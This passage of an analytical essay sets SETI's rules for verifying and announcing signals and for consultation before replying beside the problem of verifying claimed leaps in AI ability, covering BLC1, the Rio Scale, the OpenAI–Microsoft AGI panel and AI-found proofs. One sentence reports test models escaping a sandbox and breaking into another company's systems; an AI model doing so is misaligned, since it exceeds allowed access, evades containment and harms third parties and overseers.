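Scientific American's *Contact* gives a different order of events. There, the observers at Green Bank realised their mistake when the star sank and the source kept climbing, but forgot to tell the California office. Ann Druyan, the astronomer Carl Sagan's widow, then phoned the office about something else, heard about the signal and called Broad. Shostak wrote his version in the year of the alarm, so it is the safer guide to the timing. He too suspected that the leak began with an innocent phone call.

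Shostak concluded that the Declaration is not much use in practice. He argued that scientists don't need a document to know they should check a signal, and that the world will hear about it anyway. He has a point about the news, but the Declaration also encouraged observatories to monitor signals together. His colleagues considered asking another observatory for help but didn't because they were unsure about the signal, which is when a second observatory would have been most useful.

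### BLC1, 2019 to 2021

The signal Breakthrough Listen detected from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, took much longer to explain. Scientific American's *Alien Hunters Discover Mysterious Signal from Proxima Centauri* describes how an undergraduate intern found it in old data, and Sheikh and colleagues describe the investigation.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
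|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2019 | The Parkes telescope in Australia records the signal during a study of the star's flares | Nobody |
| Late October 2020 | The intern, Shane Smith, finds it | Breakthrough Listen |
| November 2020 | The team observes the star on three more days and finds nothing | Breakthrough Listen |
| 18 December 2020 | The Guardian reports the signal | The public |
| April to May 2021 | The team repeats the original observations and again finds nothing | |
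| October 2021 | The team publishes its explanation | |

A Breakthrough Listen scientist leaked news of the signal to The Guardian, according to the SETI Institute's *Did Proxima Centauri Just Call to Say Hello?* The team then spoke openly about it. Pete Worden, who runs the organisation behind the search, put the chance of a human cause at about 99.9%.

BLC1 was less than 4 hertz wide, drifted in frequency, and seemed to appear only when the telescope pointed at the star. The equipment had worked normally. Australia's communications regulator had no record of a transmitter at its frequency, 982 megahertz, which lies in a band reserved for aircraft.

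Sheikh and colleagues next looked for faint traces of the signal in the comparison pointings. The flare study's observations lasted 30 minutes each on the star but only 5 on each comparison source, and most of those sources were quasars, which added noise. A constant signal would therefore have been about 3 times weaker relative to the noise in the comparisons (√(30/5) × 48/38). BLC1 was on average 18 times as strong as the noise, so it should still have been visible at about 6 times the noise. The first eight comparisons showed nothing, and the ninth showed only a faint trace that did not drift.

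The drift did not match any known vehicle, satellite or space probe. An aircraft fast enough to cause it would have passed out of range long before the five-hour signal ended. BLC1 now looked more like an alien transmitter than it had at first.

The team found the answer by checking other days and frequencies. They found five fainter signals near 982 megahertz in the rest of the Proxima Centauri data and about 7,000 archived observations. At least three of these also appeared when the telescope was pointing somewhere else.

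If one moving transmitter broadcasts on several frequencies, each signal drifts at a rate proportional to its frequency. Sheikh and colleagues therefore searched for signals that had appeared at the same time as BLC1 with the same ratio of drift to frequency. They found 111, all of which their software had already rejected because they also appeared when the telescope was pointed elsewhere for comparison. Of these, 36 had the same shape as BLC1, and another 27 were mirror images that drifted the opposite way.

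The mirror images pointed to intermodulation as the cause. This happens when two signals mix in an electronic circuit and produce new ones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. Suppose one signal stays at 1,000 megahertz while another rises from 100 to 100.001. The sum rises from 1,100 to 1,100.001, but the difference falls from 900 to 899.999. A planet's motion could not do this, because it would shift every frequency in the same direction. BLC1 was also separated from three of its lookalikes by whole multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, which matches a common type of clock in digital electronics.

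The team still had to explain why BLC1 appeared only when the telescope pointed at the star. The lookalikes brightened and faded in different ways, and the team concluded that BLC1 faded by chance whenever the telescope turned away. This would be unlikely for any one signal, but the software had in effect picked the most convincing of at least 64. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of fading at the right times, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

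The team never identified the device responsible, and all the repeat observations in its paper used the same telescope, although its checklist also calls for other instruments. Neither gap weakens the interference explanation much. But the team could easily have missed the lookalike signals. Sheikh and colleagues mention that observatories could save storage by keeping only a small "postage stamp" of data around each interesting signal. If Parkes had done that, the evidence that BLC1 was interference would have been lost.

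### Scoring BLC1 on the Rio Scale

The astronomers Iván Almár and Jill Tarter proposed the Rio Scale in 2000 to tell the public how excited to be about a claimed detection. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rio 2.0*, revised it because it was giving signals higher scores than most SETI researchers thought they deserved. The score *R*, from 0 to 10, multiplies the consequences of a discovery, *Q*, by the probability that the claim is true, *δ*:

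- *R* = *Q* × *δ*
- *δ* = 10^((*J* − 10)/2)
- *J* = *A* + *B* + *C* − 20

*Q* is higher if the source is close, if people could communicate with it, and if the senders know about humanity. *A*, *B* and *C*, each scored up to 10, rate how sure scientists are that something really happened and can be studied, that it is not an instrument fault, and that it has no natural or human source. A *J* of 10 means certainty, and the probability falls by a factor of ten for every two points below that.

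Sheikh and colleagues gave BLC1 a *Q* of 7. The questionnaire gives that score if the scorer awards 3 points for a source at the nearest star, 3 because a reply could arrive within 20 years, and 1 because the senders might know about us. After their investigation, they set *A* at 6, *B* at 8 and *C* at 1. Those values make *J* −5, but they report it as 0. The correct probability is therefore about 3 in 100 million rather than the 1 in 100,000 they give, though *R* rounds to zero either way.

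A score for the day of the leak is more informative. A generous scorer could have given 10 for *B*, 7 for *A* because the signal had appeared on only one day, and 7 for *C* because no known source explained it. *J* would then have been 4 and *δ* 0.001, which agrees with Worden's 99.9%. *R* would have been 0.007. According to the scale, a *J* of 4 warrants no press interest, but the story was soon widely reported.

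Sheikh and colleagues suggest a logarithmic scale because, they say, the current one tells people little about signals like BLC1, whose scores all fall close to zero. But *J* is already logarithmic, and Forgan and colleagues advise scientists to publish it alongside *R*. A fall in *J* from 4 to −5 would have shown readers how much the investigation had achieved. The larger problem is that hardly anyone uses the scale. Forgan and colleagues admit that SETI researchers had stopped scoring their own signals and that few journalists knew the scale.

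### Whether to announce a signal before confirming it

The investigators found the right explanation in all three cases, but only the Cambridge group kept its signal quiet until it had an explanation. Penny concludes that SETI groups need plans for maintaining secrecy, especially on social media. He argues that if news of the meeting on 21 December 1967 had leaked, the headlines might have accused astronomers of hiding a message from aliens.

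Forgan and Scholz (2016), in *#FoundThem*, draw the opposite lesson from the 1997 alarm and argue that astronomers should break the news themselves. They want a team to publish its criteria for tentative and confirmed detections, and its plans for announcing them, before it starts searching. The team should already have a trusted blog and social media accounts, and statements drafted for either outcome. Its members should get media training and remove their personal details from the internet in case someone threatens them.

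If the team then finds a signal it cannot explain, it should announce the signal, submit a paper and put all the data online at the same time. It should tell people to assume a natural or human cause until someone proves otherwise, and if the signal fails a later test, it should announce that just as clearly. Forgan and Scholz cite the physicists of the OPERA experiment, who in 2011 published a measurement of particles that seemed to travel faster than light. The physicists said the result was probably a mistake and published it mainly so that others could help them look for a flaw, which was later found.

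Following this advice and announcing the signal immediately would have done little good in 1997, because the team traced it to a satellite within a day or so. Forgan and Scholz partly allow for this by wanting the team to do its best to refute the signal first. Their approach suits BLC1 better. The BLC1 team had known about the signal for about seven weeks when the story leaked, and did not publish an explanation for another ten months. If it had released the data in November 2020, other astronomers could have helped search for similar signals, and the first news reports could have linked to the evidence.

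Announcing signals early would not necessarily cause constant false alarms. BLC1 was the first signal in more than five years of Breakthrough Listen that needed such an extensive investigation. A team could promise to publish any signal it still cannot explain after, say, two weeks. The 2026 Declaration sets no such deadline.

Silence also makes hoaxes easier. In *SETI and the Media*, Shostak (2004) recalls that in the late 1990s someone broke into the SETI League's e-mail forum and claimed to have received a signal from the star system EQ Pegasi. The BBC's website reported it within days, and astronomers in Australia used telescope time to check it. Journalists who already know where real teams publish their data can dismiss such a claim more quickly.

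### What no signal has tested

The good record on verification is less reassuring than it looks, because all three signals had ordinary explanations and any team that kept looking for one was bound to be right. None of the teams had to decide that it had looked for long enough. *How to Respond to a SETI Detection*, a 2002 conference paper, noted that no apparent detection had yet survived a check by a second observatory, and no second observatory confirmed BLC1 either. So nobody has had to use the Declaration's rules on announcing a confirmed detection, informing the UN or holding back a reply.

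The Cambridge group was looking for quasars, which fits Garrett's expectation that the discoverer will probably not be a SETI researcher. Penny thinks the group's checks anticipated much of what the Declaration later recommended, and he urges SETI researchers to make the rules known throughout astronomy. Good scientists can probably work out the checks for themselves, but they are less likely to arrive at the other rules. Hewish and Ryle, for example, thought of handing the matter to a national academy or burning the records, neither of which the Declaration recommends.

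## Consultation before any reply, and the dispute over messaging

Ryle had talked of burning the pulsar records because people would want to reply to an artificial signal. The Declaration addressed the same worry with a milder rule that nobody should reply before international consultation. Every version since 1989 has included this rule, but the Academy has never settled who would hold the consultation or how. The rule also covers only replies, and every message people have sent to the stars so far was unsolicited.

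### Four wordings of one rule

Under the eighth principle of the 1989 text, nobody should respond "until appropriate international consultations have taken place". The International Academy of Astronautics left the procedure for these consultations to a separate agreement. Taken literally, the principle didn't require anyone to accept the result, so a group that disliked it could have replied once the talks were over.

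The 2010 version, which the SETI Institute publishes, was stricter. Its signatories promised to seek the "guidance and consent" of the UN or a similarly representative body before replying. The drafters presumably meant that the body could refuse, although seeking consent is not quite the same as getting it. The new text no longer mentioned a separate agreement, so the promise depended on a UN procedure that did not exist.

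According to Garrett and colleagues, the wording in the October 2024 draft was stronger than in the 2010 version, while the August 2025 draft offered something less stringent for discussion. They quote neither draft. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Chair's Notes* (2024) record a suggestion, made at the meeting that discussed the October 2024 draft, that the text should not be too prescriptive. This may help explain the softer draft, although the suggestion concerned the whole document. By late September 2025 the drafters had settled on the wording that the Academy adopted.

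Under that wording, SETI researchers should cooperate with consultations on whether to reply and what to say, and "pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent". This is firmer than the 1989 rule because people have to wait for a result, but weaker than the 2010 rule because it doesn't require anyone's consent. The International Academy of Astronautics again leaves the procedure to a separate agreement, 37 years after it first did so.

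The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), a press release, presents the rule as a "No Reply" consensus and describes the decision whether to reply as one for all of humanity. According to *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, Garrett expects his own committee to advise against replying. But if no government ever called the consultations, astronomers would have no outcome to wait for. A cautious astronomer would then have to stay silent forever, while an impatient one could argue that the rule had lapsed.

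### The procedure that governments never took up

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995) proposed the missing procedure. The UN's committee on outer space would hold consultations open to every interested state, alongside discussions in other organisations, with the aim of producing recommendations that reflected a consensus. The UN General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send a message and what it should say. Any message would go out on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see it before transmission.

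This draft's eighth principle says that no state should send any communication to extraterrestrial intelligence before consultation, whether or not anyone has found a signal. That is broader than the account in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013), which describes the draft as concentrating on what to do after a detection. The accompanying paper, the International Academy of Astronautics' *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications*, also treats unsolicited messages as raising essentially the same question as replies. The draft therefore covered more kinds of message than the 2026 Declaration does, but it was addressed to states and would have restrained private groups only by asking states not to cooperate with them.

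The Academy could not start the process itself, because only member governments can bring a matter before the UN committee. Michaud recounts in *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (1997) that the Academy's president had written to the members' foreign ministers a year earlier. Some governments were interested, but none agreed to introduce the draft, and each apparently preferred that another go first. Members of the Academy's SETI committee presented the draft to the UN committee in 2000, but states never adopted it.

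The Academy had hoped to follow the example of the Outer Space Treaty, which grew out of a non-binding declaration. The comparison was optimistic, because governments in the 1960s were already launching spacecraft and had reason to want rules, whereas in 2000 nobody had a signal to answer.

Disagreement among SETI researchers also helped to defeat the draft. Cooper and Hanks call the draft the "Second Protocol" and report that the argument over messaging threatened to split the community. Some members left the committee's work over the issue in 2006. Garrett, without giving names or a date, recalled that during the last attempt people fell out and became aggressive, and that "it was no longer a scientific argument, it was personal". He says less about the positions they were defending.

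Garrett is wary of trying again, though he is confident that most of the current committee would oppose unsolicited messages. Michaud reported a similar majority in 1997, when most people in the debate wanted consultation before any message, solicited or not. So the committee probably left messaging out of the Declaration to avoid another dispute, not because its members were evenly divided.

### What people have already sent

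The best-known transmission dates from 1974, when the astronomer Frank Drake used the Arecibo telescope to send a message towards M13, a cluster of stars 25,000 light years away. Gertz explains in Scientific American's *This Ain't Your Grandma's SETI* that Drake chose such a distant target partly to reduce the risk that somebody hostile might be listening. Ryle objected after the message had been sent.

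Later senders chose nearer targets and invited the public to contribute. A large dish at Evpatoria in Crimea sent the Cosmic Call messages and the Teen Age Message, which included material from a group of Russian teenagers. Lone Signal, a private company, sent messages from users around the world through a dish at Madley in England. Haqq-Misra and colleagues found that none of the senders had consulted internationally to any significant extent. No international body authorised the transmissions, so in practice senders needed permission only from whoever controlled the transmitter.

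The 2026 rule would cover none of these, because a footnote excludes messages sent before a confirmed detection. The footnote also seems to exclude answers to a candidate signal. Newspapers reported BLC1 in December 2020, and the team published its explanation the following October. During those ten months, anyone with a suitable dish could have sent an answer to Proxima Centauri without breaking the 2026 rule, since nobody had confirmed the signal. The 1989 wording is better on this point because it covers a response to "a signal or other evidence".

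### Whether the Earth is already detectable

The main defence of messaging is that it reveals nothing new. Haqq-Misra and colleagues attribute a version of this argument to Alexander Zaitsev, the Russian radio engineer behind the Evpatoria messages, and Douglas Vakoch, an American psychologist who favours transmitting. Aliens with good telescopes could find life on Earth by studying the sunlight the planet reflects, and they might also see its city lights.

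Sunlight reflected from the Earth would show a distant civilization that there is life here, but not necessarily technology. Oxygen has been building up in the Earth's atmosphere for more than two billion years, so any civilization that wanted to interfere with living planets has had plenty of time. Radio signals have been leaving the Earth for only about a century. A civilization concerned only with technological rivals would have learned of us recently, if at all.

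Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how far away aliens could detect various transmissions. The distance is proportional to √(*PG*/*Bν*), where *P* is the transmitter's power, *G* measures how tightly it focuses the beam, *B* is the bandwidth and *ν* is the frequency. A wider bandwidth shortens the distance because the receiver lets in more noise. The figures below assume that the aliens have a receiving area of one square kilometre.

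| Transmission | Bandwidth | Detectable distance |
|---|---|---|
| Television carrier wave | 1 hertz | 50 light years |
| Arecibo radar, single tone | 0.1 hertz | 200,000 light years |
| Arecibo radar, broadband | 20 million hertz | 4.5 light years |
| Evpatoria, single tone | 0.1 hertz | 20,000 light years |
| Lone Signal | 60,000 hertz | 1.5 light years |

Some of these numbers are rough. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also list an American early-warning radar at 60,000 light years, but their own formula should give a figure closer to 3,000. Even so, radars are clearly the strongest signals by far, though each beam covers a small part of the sky. Television carriers are much weaker but reach all the nearby stars.

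Gertz says that deliberate messages are far easier to detect than old television broadcasts, while Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that the messages sent so far are much harder to detect than the Earth's ordinary transmissions. By the figures above, Gertz is right about a powerful single tone sent from Evpatoria, which aliens could detect at 400 times the distance of a television carrier, but wrong about Lone Signal, whose message would become too faint for the assumed receiver well before it reached the nearest star, 4.2 light years away.

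Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that messages weaker than existing leakage add no significant risk and should continue. Lone Signal paid for the study, though the researchers state that the company had no influence on their work. The result was reassuring for the company, but its messages were safe mainly because nobody was likely to receive them. Their safety also depended on how the company used its dish. If it had put the same power into a tone 0.1 hertz wide, the range would have been about 1,200 light years, according to the formula.

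In *Ten Decisions That Could Shake the World*, Michaud gives the best answer to the claim that it is too late to hide. He accepts that the Earth is already sending signals into space, but asks whether people should make it more detectable. Aliens may not be looking for radio signals, or may lack an antenna large enough to pick ours up. He cites Shostak's estimate that they would need one about the size of Manhattan to receive our radio and television. Michaud proposes keeping the power of the Earth's signals at or below its present level until we know more about whoever is listening.

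His limit would allow television, existing radars and weak messages like Lone Signal's. It would need an exception for some new radars, because astronomers use radar to track asteroids that might hit the Earth. Zaitsev's side has a point, since the benefit of finding a dangerous asteroid is much easier to establish than the danger of being overheard.

### Whether contact is worth the risk

Vakoch has also argued that aliens may be listening without transmitting. If every civilization only listens, none will hear from another, so one has to transmit first. A message might have value even if no answer comes. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that it could preserve a record of human culture after humanity has died out, and that preparing it can interest people in science.

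Brin, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer, replies in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that listening should come first. He wants a network of perhaps a thousand amateur radio telescopes that could watch nearly the whole sky for brief signals. He is not predicting an invasion, and he considers Stephen Hawking's warning about aliens who come to plunder the Earth far-fetched. He objects that a few radio astronomers are resisting consultation about a step that nobody could reverse. In February 2015, Brin, Elon Musk and others signed a statement calling for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message.

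The two sides also disagree about what advanced aliens would be like. Carl Sagan thought that aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves, so those that survived would be peaceful and have little urge to expand. Brin answers that rabbits are not aggressive but spread very quickly. Gertz suggests that aliens may be silent because they know that revealing themselves is dangerous. He assumes that any aliens we meet will be vastly more advanced than we are. This weakens his case against messaging, because such aliens are also the most likely to have detected us already.

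Gertz is more persuasive about the senders' lack of planning. Anyone who sends a message to a star 20 light years away needs a telescope ready to receive an answer 40 years later, and he says the senders have no such plans. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that a serious programme aimed at stars within 50 light years would have to transmit for at least a century. The messages so far were brief, so they created little risk but had little chance of starting a conversation.

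Haqq-Misra and colleagues tried to express the question as an equation. The value of sending messages is the probability that aliens detect them, multiplied by the expected benefit or harm of the response, plus any other benefits and minus the cost. They did not estimate the probability or the response, because there are no data for either. They consider it premature to call powerful transmissions a threat and leave the decision to people's beliefs about aliens. That seems right, but it makes the question of who decides more important, because reasonable people will disagree and any one of them with a transmitter could act alone.

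### When the most optimistic person decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. They all want to do what is best, but they estimate the action's value separately and their estimates differ. If each person acts whenever their own estimate is favourable, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic person approves, even if all the others were right to hold back.

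Suppose that sending a powerful message would be a mistake, and that ten groups can send one. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one sends a message is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty equally careful groups, it is about 92%, because there are more groups that could make the mistake.

People who know the same facts and read the same books will not judge independently. If all ten groups always reach the same conclusion, they act as one group, and the chance falls to 5%. If they all agree half the time and judge independently the other half, the chance is about 23%. The 40% figure is therefore an upper limit for groups whose judgements tend to agree.

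But shared errors also make consultation less useful. Suppose ten groups each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to send a message, and a majority must agree before anyone acts. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six make the mistake is about 3 in a million. If they all share the same error, the chance is still 5%. A consultation limited to astronomers who grew up with Sagan's peaceful aliens might approve a message unanimously and still be wrong, which is a good reason to include historians, lawyers and people who have no wish to send anything.

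The unilateralist's curse does not show that messaging is a mistake. If messaging were a good idea, the ability to act alone would help, because only one group would have to recognise this. The argument matters most when an action is irreversible, since an overcautious group can still send a message later but nobody can recall one already sent. The same reasoning applies to AI developers and is one argument for them to agree on shared limits.

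A confirmed detection would make the problem worse. Michaud expects the desire to answer to be nearly overwhelming, and everyone would know where to aim. He points out that some civilizations would be too far away for most transmitters to reach. One within range might receive a mix of offers of scientific exchange, attempts at religious conversion and threats of extermination.

### What a consultation rule would need

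Somebody has to be responsible for starting the consultation. The 1995 draft stalled because each government waited for another, and the Academy had no power to act in their place. Discoverers are already supposed to report a confirmed detection to the UN Secretary-General. Under a future agreement, that report could trigger the consultation, and the Secretary-General would invite governments and scientific bodies to a first meeting within, say, 30 days. For unsolicited messages, the trigger could be a request to use a powerful transmitter.

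The procedure also has to produce a decision. A requirement for consensus reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most reluctant participant decides. If 60 states each had a 95% chance of agreeing to a message, the chance that all would agree would be 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. The General Assembly can decide important questions by a two-thirds majority, which is more workable. Under the 1995 draft, however, it would have acted on recommendations that reflected a consensus.

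A deadline would stop governments from blocking a decision by doing nothing. It should come with a rule for what happens if they miss it, such as one extension followed by a vote. There is no scientific need to hurry. If the aliens are 100 light years away, a year of consultation adds half a percent to a 200-year exchange. But people may lose patience much sooner, and a known deadline would give them a reason to wait.

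Finally, the rule has to cover everyone who can transmit. The Declaration gives guidance to SETI researchers, but a company, a government or a religious group could also send a message. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think the decision may in practice fall to wealthy people or corporations, and they consider a complete ban impossible to enforce. They estimate that a century of narrowband transmission would cost only several million dollars.

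Regulating transmitters would be easier than finding everyone who might want to use one. Gertz proposes that government agencies forbid the use of radio telescopes for unauthorised messages. National regulators could extend this to any dish above a certain power and apply it to both replies and unsolicited messages, with an exception for asteroid radar. A sender could still move to a country without such a rule, so the countries with the most powerful transmitters would have to adopt it together.

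## Verifying a claimed leap in AI ability

SETI's rules on announcing a discovery and replying to a signal take effect once astronomers have confirmed a detection. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of a confirmed detection, and one policy analyst has proposed creating one by copying SETI.

### Castro's institute

In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, calls for a "Search for Artificial General Intelligence" institute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. The institute would seek agreement on the signs of AGI, how to test for it, its different levels, and what researchers should do if they found it. It would also be a clearing house for evidence, taking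 reports from developers who chose to share their results and from whistleblowers who knew of researchers hiding theirs.

Castro meant this as a moderate alternative to activists' calls for a six-month pause in AI research and others' proposals for an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He objected that such proposals try to manage AGI before anyone knows whether it is possible. He compared the danger from AGI to that from hostile aliens, calling both "hypothetical, unprovable, and potentially catastrophic", and pointed out that fear of aliens does not paralyse government policy on radio signals or space exploration.

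The comparison is weak because AI companies are trying to build what Castro wants to look for, while nothing astronomers do makes aliens more likely to exist.

AI companies have already reported dangerous hacking abilities in their models, while SETI has had no comparable event in more than sixty years of searching. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricted one of them in April 2026 because of an unexpected jump in hacking ability. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, it was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to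 find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

Castro is still right that human extinction by AI is hypothetical. But his threshold was AGI, and he wrote that the models of his day were not the ones provoking fears for humanity's survival. Models became dangerously good at hacking before anyone had agreed on whether AGI had arrived, so an institute that waited for AGI could have missed the more urgent discovery. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) asks the better question of what evidence of a new ability would compel regulators to act. Its example is early 2020, when governments hesitated over COVID-19 partly because they did not recognise that the outbreak had already crossed a threshold.

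### An announcement without a test

At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed AGI had arrived, but he left readers to decide whether the model qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, soon agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

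Evidence for the claim came from ARC Prize, an independent group that tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system has to work out the goal for itself. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of the levels. It scored 62.7% with the group's standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives 66% for the standard setup.) So a software detail could determine whether Astra seemed to have mastered the test or failed more than a third of it. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

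OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GDPval, the company's own benchmark for such work, is the one closest to that definition. The launch materials for GPT-6 Astra included many other scores, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that they left out GDPval.

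### The panel that would have verified AGI

A year earlier, such an announcement could have had legal consequences. The closest thing to a post-detection protocol for AGI was part of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest commercial partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so the companies needed to know when AGI began. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

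On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a different method. If it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Much depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

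This arrangement was better than SETI's in one way, because both companies had reason to want a neutral judge. OpenAI stood to gain from AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. Under SETI's Declaration, by contrast, discoverers judge their own discovery.

But a judge also needs a standard for assessing the claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had not defined AGI, published criteria or named the panel's members. Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, so the company could avoid a review by not declaring it. The terms also did little for safety, since they allowed Microsoft to use models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails" but did not say what those were.

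The panel appears to have lost its purpose within six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman's answer to a reporter in September supports him. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

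Brockman announced the AGI era about four months after the point when such an announcement would no longer cost anyone money. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have had good reason to contest a formal declaration, which would also have started a review. Without those terms, he could let his listeners decide what AGI meant.

### Mathematical proofs

People can check an AI model's mathematics much more reliably than a claim that the model is AGI. A proof contains the evidence for its own result, so a reader can check it without access to the model or trust in the company. But a correct proof does not by itself show that the model discovered anything.

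In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 model had identified ten problems by Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* explains that the site listed the problems as open because Bloom had not known about these papers, not because they were unsolved. Weil deleted his post.

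The solutions were real, but they came from people, like the signals that SETI searches keep tracing back to human transmitters. Finding forgotten papers is a useful ability, but it is different from solving problems that no one else has solved. Checking the proofs could not have shown which of the two had happened, so it took someone who knew where the solutions came from to tell.

OpenAI was more careful in May 2026, when one of its internal models disproved another of Erdős's conjectures. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, as *n*^(1 + *o*(1)), where *o*(1) shrinks to zero as *n* increases. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, which disproves the conjecture because *δ* is a fixed number above zero, however small. The mathematician Will Sawin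 has since shown that *δ* can be 0.014.

Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain the construction in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. It starts with a regular lattice of points in a high-dimensional space, where each point is a list of *f* complex numbers and each number marks a position in a plane. Certain steps from one lattice point to another have a length of exactly 1 in all *f* planes. If there are *U* such steps, taking each one from every point in a large region gives about *U*/2 pairs per point. Keeping only one number from each list then puts all the points in a single plane, with each of these pairs still one unit apart. The hard part is to find lattices in which *U* grows fast enough as *f* increases. The model did this with tools from algebraic number theory, a field that few people had expected to help.

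Nine outside mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the proof and rewrote it in a shorter and more general form. The model's proof controlled how a whole set of prime numbers factorise in the number systems it used, and Sawin saw that controlling a single prime was enough. Having rebuilt the argument in this way, the mathematicians are unlikely to have overlooked a gap in it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* notes that OpenAI had asked for their paper. This matters less than it would if readers had to rely on the mathematicians' opinion, because anyone with the right training can read the proof.

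Outsiders can check much less about how the model found it. OpenAI (2026) says that it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and that the model was not built for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company published success rates for different amounts of computing, but only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. The theorem holds regardless, but any estimate of the model's ability depends on these details, because a model that succeeds on its first attempt is far more capable than one that needs ten thousand.

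Review by nine experts also becomes impractical when there are many results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Nine reviewers for each manuscript would have meant nearly 6,500 reviews. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is only 0.4% of the total, but hardly anyone could have read the others closely by then.

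Computers can do much of this work. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it would reject a step with the wrong sign. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they care about, but this is usually a much smaller job than checking the proof. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for such a check, which left almost 400 for people to read.

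The number of attempts matters here too. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, and that rate is more informative about its ability than the count alone.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October, and the Lean version was ready the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October, so a computer had confirmed that the proof was correct before most mathematicians knew it existed. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand the results. Astronomers needed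 about a year to explain BLC1 after they noticed it, because they had to search for every other possible cause, whereas Lean only had to check the steps of the proof.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A proof can show that a model has an ability, but safety often depends on showing that it lacks a dangerous ability or tendency, which no single document can prove. The evidence is a large collection of tests and records, most of which belong to the company whose model is under review.

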